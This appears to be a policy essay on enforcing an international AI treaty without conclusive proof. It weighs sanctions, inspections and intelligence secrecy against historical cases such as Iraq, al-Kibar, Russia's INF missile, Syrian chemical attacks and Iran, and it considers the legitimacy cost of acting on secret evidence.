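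Under an AI treaty, many states could probably take countermeasures at the same time. The Commission gives disarmament as an example of a treaty in which each party's compliance depends on everyone else's, so a breach injures all of them. The law of treaties also allows any party to such an agreement to suspend its own obligations after a serious violation. But an accuser that did this under an AI treaty would be resuming the kind of AI development it wanted to stop.

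The drafters can avoid most of the legal risk by writing the penalty into the agreement. Suppose the parties promise to supply one another with chips, but agree that any of them may suspend deliveries to a member that cannot account for more than 5,000 missing chips within 30 days. A state that suspends deliveries under this clause is using a right that the accused state granted it. The suspension remains lawful even if the missing chips later turn up in a warehouse. MIRI's draft treaty gives its council a range of penalties but does not tie each one to a stated finding.

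The Entity List already allows BIS to act on missing information. BIS may list a company that misleads its inspectors or keeps them out. It may also treat a company as a significant risk if the company's government persistently prevents an inspection, even though the company can't control this. The rule makes some sense for a covert AI project, since the government may be the one hiding it. But a government with something to hide can also bring sanctions on an innocent company by refusing inspections.

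### How to use a secret without publishing it

The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019) that governments often want to expose a violator but keep quiet for fear of revealing how they found out. An international body can help if it can receive intelligence, check it and act on it without spreading it further. Carnegie and Carson found that states shared more intelligence with the IAEA after the agency improved its protection of secrets in the early 1990s, and that there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities afterwards.

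The improvement followed the discovery of Iraq's secret programme and the end of the Cold War. Either event might have made governments more willing to share intelligence, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from better secrecy. Carnegie and Carson also warn that a body that relies on donated intelligence gives influence to the states that have the most of it. Those states choose which violations to report, and may leave out those of their friends.

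MIRI's November 2025 agreement would make such sharing between its two main members very difficult, because its technical body could not withhold anything from either. If American intelligence gave that body the engineer's account of a Chinese data centre, the Chinese government would receive it too and could probably identify him.

In *Kadi II*, the judges accepted that security may justify withholding evidence from the accused, who might receive a summary instead. But the authority imposing sanctions has to satisfy the judges that secrecy is necessary. If it won't show the evidence even to them, they decide on what it has disclosed and reject any reason that this material doesn't support. Intelligence agencies may be reluctant to show European judges material that they might not share with most European governments.

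The International Criminal Court lets its prosecutors promise confidentiality for material that they use only to find other evidence. In the Court's first case, against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, prosecutors had collected more than 200 documents on these terms, mostly from the UN, and some of them might have helped the defence. In June 2008 the judges halted the proceedings because the prosecutors could not hand the documents over. The trial did not begin until January 2009, after the sources had agreed to let the judges see the documents.

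The same idea, used more sparingly, would suit AI inspections. Inspectors could use the engineer's account to decide which industrial park to visit without making it part of the case. Any penalty would then depend on what they found there or on the accused's refusal to let them in, both of which the agency could publish. This would work better for a hall full of servers than for forbidden research by a small team, where the informant's account may be the only evidence.

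### Enough states to impose a cost

A sanction also has to hurt its target, which usually takes more than one country. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could together severely restrict a country's access to advanced chips, but each would weigh the evidence separately, and companies in all five would lose sales. EU sanctions need the agreement of all 27 member governments. At the UN, any permanent member of the Security Council can block new sanctions, and in March 2024 Russia used its veto to end the panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Eleven countries set up their own monitoring team later that year, but its reports don't carry the Council's authority.

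Stopping chip sales would do little to stop a small covert project. The owners of the hidden hall already have their chips, and smugglers have moved far more than 10,000 chips into China despite American controls. It would mainly hurt the country's ordinary AI companies, which need new chips every year, so it may still deter a government that cares about its AI industry.

A government also can't take away what the accused doesn't have. American export rules already keep the most advanced chips from Chinese companies, which limits what the US could threaten to withhold with a further ban. But a government can still suspend export approvals it has granted, which makes them useful in a negotiation. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department had approved almost 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, though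 none had shipped by then.

Experts disagree about how much the Megaspeed listing will affect the company. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls, noted that BIS left out a designation that extends the restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Most NVIDIA chips come from Taiwan, so he expected essentially no effect. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default. The second reading seems more convincing for the most advanced chips. Companies can also avoid a listing altogether by creating new subsidiaries, which some listed Chinese technology firms did within weeks, according to research cited in Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*.

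A government may also decide that a sanction would do it too much harm. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an American interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. In Megaspeed's case, Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department had supported a listing for months. Trump said that his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have delayed it to avoid an escalation with China, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. BIS acted only after weeks of press coverage of espionage allegations about a former Megaspeed executive. China's foreign ministry called the allegations unsubstantiated. The evidence test was easy to meet throughout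 and had little to do with the timing.

Some governments restrict all buyers, so they don't need evidence against any particular one. A week before the Megaspeed listing, the Commerce Department began requiring licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely to divert them. It also requires a licence for sales to data centres that rent Chinese companies more computing power than about 330 advanced NVIDIA chips provide, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. But these rules treat honest and dishonest buyers the same, so they give buyers little reason to be honest.

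### The accusation of 8 September 2026

The American accusation against six Chinese AI companies is the closest recent example of one great power publicly assessing another's AI development from incomplete evidence. The accusation was that they copied models' outputs, which is a different charge from covert dangerous development. Training a model on answers from another developer's model, known as distillation, is common and often legitimate.

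In an advisory, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had been extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024, using many accounts and intermediaries to hide where the requests came from. The advisory was fairly specific, accusing Moonshot AI, for example, of drawing on 18 American models through millions of queries, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

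The agencies stated the distillation as a fact and gave a likelihood only for the government's role, saying it happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" (quoted in AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). Knowing about the distillation is a much weaker charge than directing it. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that official policy encourages distillation but does not instruct companies to copy American models.

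Much of the evidence in this dispute comes from the companies that say they are victims. In February Anthropic accused three of the six firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic could count the accounts and exchanges in its logs, but it had to infer who was behind the accounts. It competes with the firms it accused, and no neutral body has examined its data. A covert training run in another country has no victim with logs, so a government investigating one would start with much less evidence.

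China's commerce ministry rejected the claims, described distillation as common practice and accused Washington of double standards. It promised "resolute countermeasures", a term governments use loosely for any retaliation, if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chinese officials had been somewhat more flexible in private talks in Chengdu in July. An American official quoted by Reuters said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitment.

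No penalty for distillation appears to have followed. Bessent had threatened sanctions and Entity List designations on 23 July, before the advisory came out. The advisory itself recommended defensive steps. It said American companies should watch for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. By mid-October the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). In November BIS listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, but it did so over the risk of chip diversion, as it did for the other five of the six companies added alongside Megaspeed. Alibaba called the decision "erroneous" and said Apex had never diverted restricted chips,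 according to Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions*.

Just Security's article, written before the advisory, outlines a possible series of penalties. The United States would start by listing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The article describes the evidence test for listing them as "relatively low" and apparently met. If listing failed, the government would cut the firms off from American cloud computing and freeze the assets of individuals who took part. Its last step would be to freeze the companies' own assets. At each stage, it would announce what the firms had to do to have the penalties lifted, such as dismantling their networks of fake accounts.

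The phases would give the firms a chance to stop before the penalties became severe. But American officials would still judge both the original accusation and whether the firms had complied. China could also respond by restricting exports of rare earths, which the United States can't easily replace. And a listing may not affect the conduct that prompted it. The Entity List limits what a company can buy from America, but anyone with a false name and a payment card can query a chatbot. BIS listed Z.AI, then called Zhipu AI, in January 2025, and the agencies still named it in their advisory twenty months later.

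### Matching the measure to the evidence

The evidence a state needs before acting should rise with the harm the action would do to an innocent target, as the threshold formula implies. Asking a question requires little evidence because a mistaken question does little harm, while sabotage requires the most because it cannot be undone. Chip restrictions belong in the middle because governments can lift them quickly and seldom break any law by imposing them. Asset freezes require more evidence than chip restrictions because they can ruin a company, and freezing a state's own property is usually lawful only if the breach was real.

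The harsher measures require a well-supported judgement as well as a high probability. A judgement of 86 per cent that depends on one engineer could quickly lose its support, so the table also lists how well supported the judgement must be. The table's probability ranges follow the phrases that American intelligence analysts use, but nobody can derive the exact figures because they depend on how a government weighs the danger of the project against the danger of war.

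An accuser doesn't have to finish one measure before starting the next. Ten thousand chips can pass the draft treaty's training limit in three days, so the accuser should send its questions and request an inspection on the same day. If the treaty makes refusing an inspection a breach, a refusal could justify chip restrictions.

| Measure | Probability of a breach needed (author's synthesis) | Support needed (author's synthesis) | If the accusation was false |
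|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the accused | No minimum | One specific discrepancy, such as a gap in the chip register | The accused loses some time |
| Inspection | 10–20% | One report that inspectors can check at a named site | The inspectors leave, but may have seen some secrets |
| Chip restrictions | Above 55%, or a refused inspection | Two independent sources, judged by someone other than the accuser | States lift them, but the lost months remain |
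| Asset freezes | Above 80% | High confidence, a summary that the accused can answer, and review by a court or similar body | The owner gets the assets back and should receive compensation |
| Sabotage | Above 95% | High confidence from several independent sources, and no slower measure that could still work | The attacker can pay for the damage but not undo it |

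## How past enforcement on assessed evidence turned out

Governments have acted on assessed evidence of forbidden weapons many times, and in some cases enough has since come out to check their judgement. This section covers five cases from the past quarter-century: Iraq before the 2003 war, a building in the Syrian desert, a Russian missile, chemical attacks in Syria, and Iran since June 2025. American analysts were badly wrong about Iraq. They were right about the building and almost certainly right about the missile, but neither Syria nor Russia complied as a result.

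### Iraq, 2002–2003

In September 2002, while Congress was debating an attack on Iraq, several senators asked the American intelligence agencies for a joint assessment of Iraq's weapons programmes, known as a National Intelligence Estimate. The agencies had never written one on that subject alone, according to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate Intelligence Committee's 2004 inquiry. They finished this one in about three weeks.

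*Key Judgments* (2002), the Estimate's summary, records the analysts' high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its weapons programmes, including the nuclear one. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. The high-confidence claim about chemical and biological weapons was wrong, while the moderate-confidence judgement was right that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon.

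Some of the evidence was that Iraq had never accounted to UN inspectors for all the weapons it owned before the 1991 Gulf War. The analysts took this as a sign that Saddam Hussein was hiding up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country, found no such missiles. It concluded that Iraq had secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had kept poor records of what it destroyed. The 10,000 missing chips in the invented case are the same kind of evidence.

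Other evidence concerned things that Iraq really was buying. The agencies agreed that Iraq wanted high-strength aluminium tubes, and most thought they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges, though the department still believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, and called the evidence for a restarted programme inadequate. Both dissenting agencies were right about the tubes.

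The claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories depended almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. German officers questioned him and passed on their reports, but the CIA could not interview him until a year after the invasion. Analysts had counted other sources as corroboration, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator. The agency's warning never reached the people writing the Estimate.

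The analysts also judged, with high confidence, that they were missing parts of Iraq's programmes because of its "vigorous denial and deception efforts". Iraq had deceived inspectors before 1991, so the suspicion was reasonable. But once analysts expect a guilty state to leave no trace, they have no reason to change their minds when a search finds nothing.

The public text left out some of the remaining doubt. The classified summary begins "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, while the CIA's public version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), begins "Iraq has continued". An appendix by the Parliament of Australia, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, marks all the words that the public version omitted.

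UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, after four years away. By mid-March they had made more than 700 inspections at about 400 sites. On 7 March Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, reported that inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also said that documents describing Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic and that the aluminium tubes were probably not for centrifuges. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, told the Security Council the same day that the remaining work would take months, not years.

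The inspectors did find one breach: Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, as the Estimate had said. Iraq was destroying its stock under UN supervision when the war began. Within four months, inspectors with access had confirmed a correct claim, cast doubt on several false ones and started to remedy the violation.

The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March anyway. The Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no sign of a concerted effort to restart the nuclear programme. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that politicians had made analysts change their conclusions, though it said the analysts' working environment did not encourage scepticism. The error was discovered too late to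 prevent the war, which, together with the violence that followed, killed well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians.

### The building at al-Kibar

On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel did not admit this until 2018. Before the attack, it had shown American officials photographs taken inside the building during construction. The structure in the photographs closely resembled a North Korean reactor that produces plutonium.

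American analysts had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for separating plutonium from used fuel and no sign of work on warheads. George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he based his decision on the second judgement. He told Israel's prime minister that he could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his own intelligence agencies would say that it had a weapons programme. Israel had much the same evidence and agreed that the building was a reactor, but it had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb. Its threshold for acting was lower, and it attacked alone.

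The IAEA heard about the site only after Israel bombed it. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) records that the director-general told the board in June 2008 about information alleging that Israel had destroyed an unfinished reactor. Inspectors visited once that month, but Syria had already cleared the wreckage and put up a new building. Their samples still contained particles of processed uranium. According to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*, Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli bombs, but the agency thought this improbable.

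In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor, "notwithstanding the loss of information", in the words of the board's resolution (IAEA, 2011). It had also asked to visit three other sites, but wrote that it could not assess what they were or whether they were in use (IAEA, 2012). Unlike the American agencies in 2002, it did not fill such gaps by assuming deception.

After the Assad government fell in December 2024, its successor let inspectors in. In August 2026 they watched workers dig up the remains of the reactor and saw 73 tonnes of uranium metal, 55 tonnes of it in fuel rods, at a site Syria had never declared. On 9 September the board unanimously ended the 2011 finding, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026). The reactor's design was suited to producing material for weapons, though Rafael Grossi, the present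 director-general, would not say whether the programme had a military purpose. The inspectors also visited a place intended for separating plutonium. Missing evidence of such a plant had kept American confidence low in 2007. Syria may never have built it, in which case the analysts correctly judged what existed but were too cautious about Syria's plans.

This was the most successful use of force among the five cases in achieving its immediate aim. The reactor never ran, Syria did not retaliate, and the intelligence was correct. But the bombing also buried much of the evidence, and a neutral finding took another three years and eight months. Syria kept its fuel hidden for almost two decades. If the intelligence had been wrong and Israel had bombed a warehouse, outsiders might not have been sure of the mistake until 2026.

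### Russia's missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States privately accused Russia of a breach in 2013, and in July 2014 the State Department said publicly in its annual compliance report that Russia had tested a forbidden cruise missile. It stated this as a finding and gave no level of confidence. The treaty's on-site inspections had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence.

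In November 2018, Dan Coats, then the Director of National Intelligence, described how Russia had allegedly hidden its breach of the INF Treaty. The treaty let a state test a missile meant for ships or aircraft at any range from a fixed launcher on land. Coats said Russia had tested its missile this way to well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as lawful on its own, so only someone who knew that both used the same missile could see the breach. Inspectors would face a similar problem if an AI developer split a forbidden training run into several permitted jobs.

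The United States released its evidence slowly and did not publicly name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia, which had complained that the accusation lacked detail, then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly only 480 kilometres. In December 2017 the Commerce Department put two Russian companies on the Entity List for their work on the missile.

Allies became more confident in the accusation as they learned more. In July 2018 NATO's leaders said only that, without a credible Russian answer, a violation was "the most plausible assessment". That autumn the United States shared more intelligence, and the Dutch government told its parliament that it could confirm the 9M729 missile's existence and range from its own sources. On 4 December, more than four years after the public accusation, NATO's foreign ministers concluded without qualification that the missile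 violated the treaty.

In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's container and launcher near Moscow. The United States and most of its allies stayed away, arguing that a stationary exhibit could not show how far the missile could fly. On 2 February the United States suspended its obligations under the treaty and gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Sixteen days later, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

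Enforcement produced an accurate finding and united the alliance, but it did not bring Russia into compliance. Russia kept its missile, and both countries became free to build more. The breach was only part of the reason, because American officials also wanted missiles to match those of China, which the treaty had never bound. Russia also accused the United States of violations, mainly over missile-defence launchers in Romania that it said could fire cruise missiles.

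Later events support the accusation. In October 2025 Ukrainian officials said that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine more than 20 times since August, and that one missile had flown over 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has obvious reasons to accuse Russia, but the treaty had already ended, so the claim could not affect it.

### "Reasonable grounds" and the chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) at first investigated only whether someone had used chemical weapons in Syria. A separate body, run jointly with the UN, named those responsible. Russia vetoed that body's renewal in late 2017. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name perpetrators itself, and the OPCW set up the Investigation and Identification Team to do so.

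The team reaches a conclusion when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" it, the same standard that UN inquiries into war crimes use. Under UN guidance, investigators meet this standard, roughly, when they have enough reliable and consistent information that an ordinarily prudent person would believe the event happened as described. The standard is lower than proof beyond reasonable doubt and has no official percentage. The team says that it is not a court and has no power to make a final finding that a state breached the Convention. Member states decide what to do with its conclusions.

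The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah on separate days in March 2017. It concluded that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin in two of them and that a helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital in the other. Syria would not let the team in, so the investigators used interviews, medical records, satellite images, bomb fragments and laboratory samples from other sources. The sarin's chemistry was particularly useful because impurities in the samples matched the process Syria's government had used to make its declared stockpile. This evidence did not depend on a witness's honesty, although someone still had to show where the samples came from.

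Later reports blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks on Saraqib in February 2018 and Douma that April. The Douma attack killed 43 people whom the team could name. Russia and Syria rejected the findings, arguing that the Convention gives the OPCW no power to assign blame, that only the Security Council could do so, and that investigators working from abroad could not guarantee who had handled the samples. Leaked papers also showed that an OPCW engineer had doubted whether the Douma cylinders fell from the air. After further ballistic analysis, the team rejected the possibility that someone had placed them by hand.

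On 14 April 2018, a week after the Douma attack, the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at three Syrian sites on the strength of their own assessments, without waiting for an OPCW investigation. OPCW inspectors arrived in Damascus the same day. In January 2023 the team reached the same conclusion as the three governments about who was responsible, but this did not settle whether the governments had chosen the right targets. One target was a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention five months before the strikes.

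The OPCW's own measures were slow and mild. After the Ltamenah report, the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities involved. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. In November 2023 they recommended that countries restrict exports of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. Assad's government never admitted the attacks, and inspectors gained proper access only after it fell, as also happened at al-Kibar.

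### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions (UN Geneva, 2025). The finding mostly concerned past activity. Inspectors had discovered man-made uranium particles at undeclared places, and the board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), describes three sites as part of a secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had cleaned up some locations and given explanations the agency found technically implausible. The board concluded that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. It put off reporting Iran to the Security Council and supported further diplomacy.

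Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Neither government was carrying out the board's decision, and they gave a different justification. Israel said that Iran was close to building a bomb. But in March the American Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that US intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building one. Grossi said during the bombing that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. They were worried about Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium, which would let it build a bomb quickly if it decided to.

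The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known enrichment plants, and in the autumn of 2026 Grossi reported no sign that Iran had tried to repair them. The attacks also left outsiders knowing little about Iran's enriched uranium. Just before the bombing, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten weapons after further enrichment, and it had verified 432.9 kilograms of that. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the agency could say nothing about the stock's size or location. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency has said it believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site. That is enough for at least four weapons after further enrichment.

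The agency withdrew its inspectors for safety in late June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume, but by then France, Germany and Britain had started the process that restored UN sanctions. Under an unusual clause in the 2015 nuclear deal, if one party complained of a serious breach, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to end the sanctions relief, but not to stop the sanctions from returning. In late September six resolutions came back into force, requiring Iran to stop all uranium enrichment. Russia and China dispute that the resolutions were validly restored.

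In November 2025 France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States pressed the IAEA's board for another resolution. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), they reminded the board that the restored sanctions were legally binding. The Russian Federation (2025) replied that nothing in Grossi's report called for emergency action. The board adopted the resolution on 20 November, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over the same day.

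American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, two days after the United States and Iran held indirect talks in Geneva, and the inspectors stopped work again. On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) called Council action unlikely because Russia and China opposed the referral. In October the two countries voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda but lost 11 to 2, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

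Iran's government blames the attacks for what the board calls non-compliance, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The attacks cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came before them and concerned much older conduct. Access was also incomplete before the war, because Iran had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021. But the attacks did lead to the loss of access to the uranium. The Western governments respond in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that no technical or safety reason now prevents inspections, and that Iran has not told the agency exactly where its fourth declared enrichment plant is.

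By mid-November 2026 inspectors had been able to visit only the Bushehr power station. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the agency was asking Iran for "incremental steps" towards their return. Iran's deputy foreign minister said inspectors could not see the damaged plants until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met. Iran may be further from a bomb than it was in May 2025, because it has lost its known enrichment plants. But it may also have decided that it needs one, and other governments are now much less able to find out.

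### Comparing the cases

| Case | Inspectors' access before the main action | Sources | Who judged the evidence | Could states undo the action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Wide, for four months | Old accounting gaps, disputed purchases, a fabricator | The governments that invaded | No |
| Al-Kibar | None | Photographs from inside, satellite images | Israel, then the IAEA four years later | No |
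| Russia's missile | None since 2001 | American intelligence, later confirmed by an ally | The United States, then NATO | In principle, with a new treaty |
| Chemical attacks in Syria | None for the team that assigned blame | Witnesses, samples, bomb fragments, images | The OPCW's team, but three governments struck first | The suspension of rights, yes. The missile strikes, no |
| Iran | Partial | Inspectors' samples, other states' intelligence | The IAEA's board on past breaches, but Israel and the United States on the need to attack | The sanctions, yes. The bombing, no |

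American agencies had "high confidence" in their judgements about both Iraq's chemical weapons, which did not exist, and Syria's reactor, which did, so the phrase did not help distinguish good judgements from bad ones. Photographs showed the reactor, but nobody had seen Iraq's stockpile. Analysts inferred it from missing records, suspicious purchases and the word of people they had not met. An outside reviewer who asked what evidence each judgement depended on could have seen this difference at the time, as the State Department's dissenters partly did.

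Access greatly improved accuracy. In Iraq, inspectors on the ground took months to correct errors that analysts abroad had made for years. Investigators at al-Kibar and Ltamenah also reached sound conclusions without proper access, but they could use traces that the accused government had failed to remove. But access did not determine what states did next. The American government went to war two weeks after receiving the inspectors' reports of March 2003.

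No later discovery has overturned the neutral bodies' main findings, a much better record than that of the national agencies. But the neutral bodies were far slower. The OPCW's team assigned blame for Ltamenah after three years and for Douma after almost five, though for part of that time states were still arguing about whether to create the team. ElBaradei's inspectors were much faster, but only because they were already in the country and had the right to go anywhere.

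Being able to reverse an action mattered most when states had judged wrongly or incompletely. The UN lifted its sanctions on Iran under the 2015 deal and restored them in 2025, and the IAEA's board ended its finding against Syria when a new government cooperated. States could not undo the invasion of Iraq. The bombing of Iran also caused a permanent loss, though a less obvious one. Even if Iran readmitted all inspectors tomorrow, the IAEA would have to reconstruct what happened to the uranium during the months when nobody was monitoring it. A strike on a suspected AI data centre could do similar damage by giving the target's government a reason to expel the inspectors who had been counting its declared chips.

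Five cases can't show how often assessed evidence is wrong. Iraq is the one clear error, but even in a random sample, one error in five would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. These cases are also all famous rather than randomly chosen, and a selection that included Libya's negotiated surrender of its weapons programmes in 2003 would make enforcement look more effective. No selection can include breaches that nobody discovered.

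The truth about Iraq and al-Kibar came out only because the Iraqi and Syrian governments fell and outsiders could search both countries. That is unlikely to happen in the United States or China, so a mistaken accusation between them might never be corrected.

AI projects may also leave less evidence behind than nuclear or chemical weapons programs. Inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar after Syria had bulldozed the site, and 19 years after the bombing they saw workers unearth the fuel rods at a separate, undeclared site. Syria's sarin carried a chemical signature of how it was made. A training run leaves no comparable trace once its owner has erased the logs and the model.

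## What enforcement without proof costs in legitimacy

Legitimacy is the standing that leads others to accept an enforcer's decisions without coercion. A state that stops selling chips to a suspected violator needs other sellers to stop too, and they are more likely to do so if they accept that whoever judged the case had the right to judge it. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two kinds of legitimacy. An institution has sociological legitimacy if people generally believe it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy if it does have that right. An agency that hid its mistakes well could have sociological legitimacy without normative legitimacy.

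### Fair procedure and good results

An enforcer can earn acceptance by deciding fairly, which means hearing the accused, using an impartial judge and applying the same rule to everyone. It can also earn acceptance by stopping real covert projects and leaving innocent states alone. In an ordinary court, fair procedure usually leads to good results, because an open hearing exposes weak evidence.

Enforcement based on secret evidence can produce a good result through an unfair procedure. Suppose the engineer in the invented case told the truth and the accuser's sanctions end the project. The result is good, but the accused never saw the main evidence against it. If the accuser had published the engineer's account, the procedure would have been fairer, but the next engineer might have kept quiet. While the account stays secret, other governments can't distinguish a sound judgement from a lucky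 guess or a lie, so the accuser gets little credit for being right.

Buchanan and Keohane find the same conflict in the UN Security Council, whose members do their most important bargaining in private. They rate the Council poorly on transparency, but accept that if it bargained in public, its members might make speeches to outside audiences and agree on less. They weigh their criteria for legitimacy together, so a secretive body can still be legitimate if it does well enough on the other criteria.

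Researchers disagree about whether fair procedures or favorable outcomes matter more to ordinary people. Tom Tyler's survey of 1,575 Chicago residents, published in 1990, found that people's views of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought the procedures were fair. Peter Esaiasson and colleagues reported in 2019 that whether people accepted a decision depended much more on whether it went their way. Joseph Grieco and colleagues found in a 2011 survey experiment that endorsement by an international institution raised Americans' support for using force, particularly among those with little confidence in the president. None of these studies tested secret intelligence about another state's weapons or AI, but they suggest that a fair procedure would do more to persuade undecided governments than to win over the accused.

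### Evidence that only the accuser can check

If the accuser says only that "a credible witness" described a training run, the accused government can do little except deny it. A guilty government would issue the same denial, so other states learn almost nothing from it. If the accused knew who the witness was, it might be able to show that he left the company before the data hall was built. Withholding the evidence is therefore unfair to the accused and makes a mistaken accusation harder to correct.

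If the accuser is a rival of the accused and stands to gain from a sanction, other governments will discount its judgement even if its analysts were careful. They may also suspect that it kept the evidence secret because the evidence was weak. Letting an independent reviewer read the classified evidence could reduce that suspicion, but only if the accuser and the other governments all trusted the reviewer.

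### Rules that powerful states escape

The United States and China are the countries most likely to build superintelligence, and both have vetoes in the Security Council and would have them under the agreement MIRI proposed in November 2025. A smaller country could therefore lose its chips over a gap in its records while a great power continued a much more dangerous project. The smaller country's government would then have less reason to think that the rule existed to prevent a catastrophe.

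The International Criminal Court has already had this problem. Until 2016 all its full investigations were in Africa, while the United States, Russia and China remained outside the court. Burundi, South Africa and the Gambia announced in 2016 that they would leave, and critics of the court in all three countries complained of bias against Africans. South Africa and the Gambia later reversed their decisions. Burundi's leaders had a more personal motive, because the court's prosecutor was already looking into killings there. Unequal enforcement gives states that fear an investigation a respectable reason to leave and other states a reason to sympathise with them.

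### How one false accusation weakens the next

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how a false accusation can make later, true ones less credible. Suppose other governments think there is an 80 per cent chance that the accuser is careful and a 20 per cent chance that it is careless. Either type would accuse a guilty state 80 per cent of the time. A careful accuser would also accuse an innocent state 5 per cent of the time, and a careless one 50 per cent. If these governments initially thought there was a 20 per cent chance that the accused state was guilty, an accusation would raise that to about 59 per cent.

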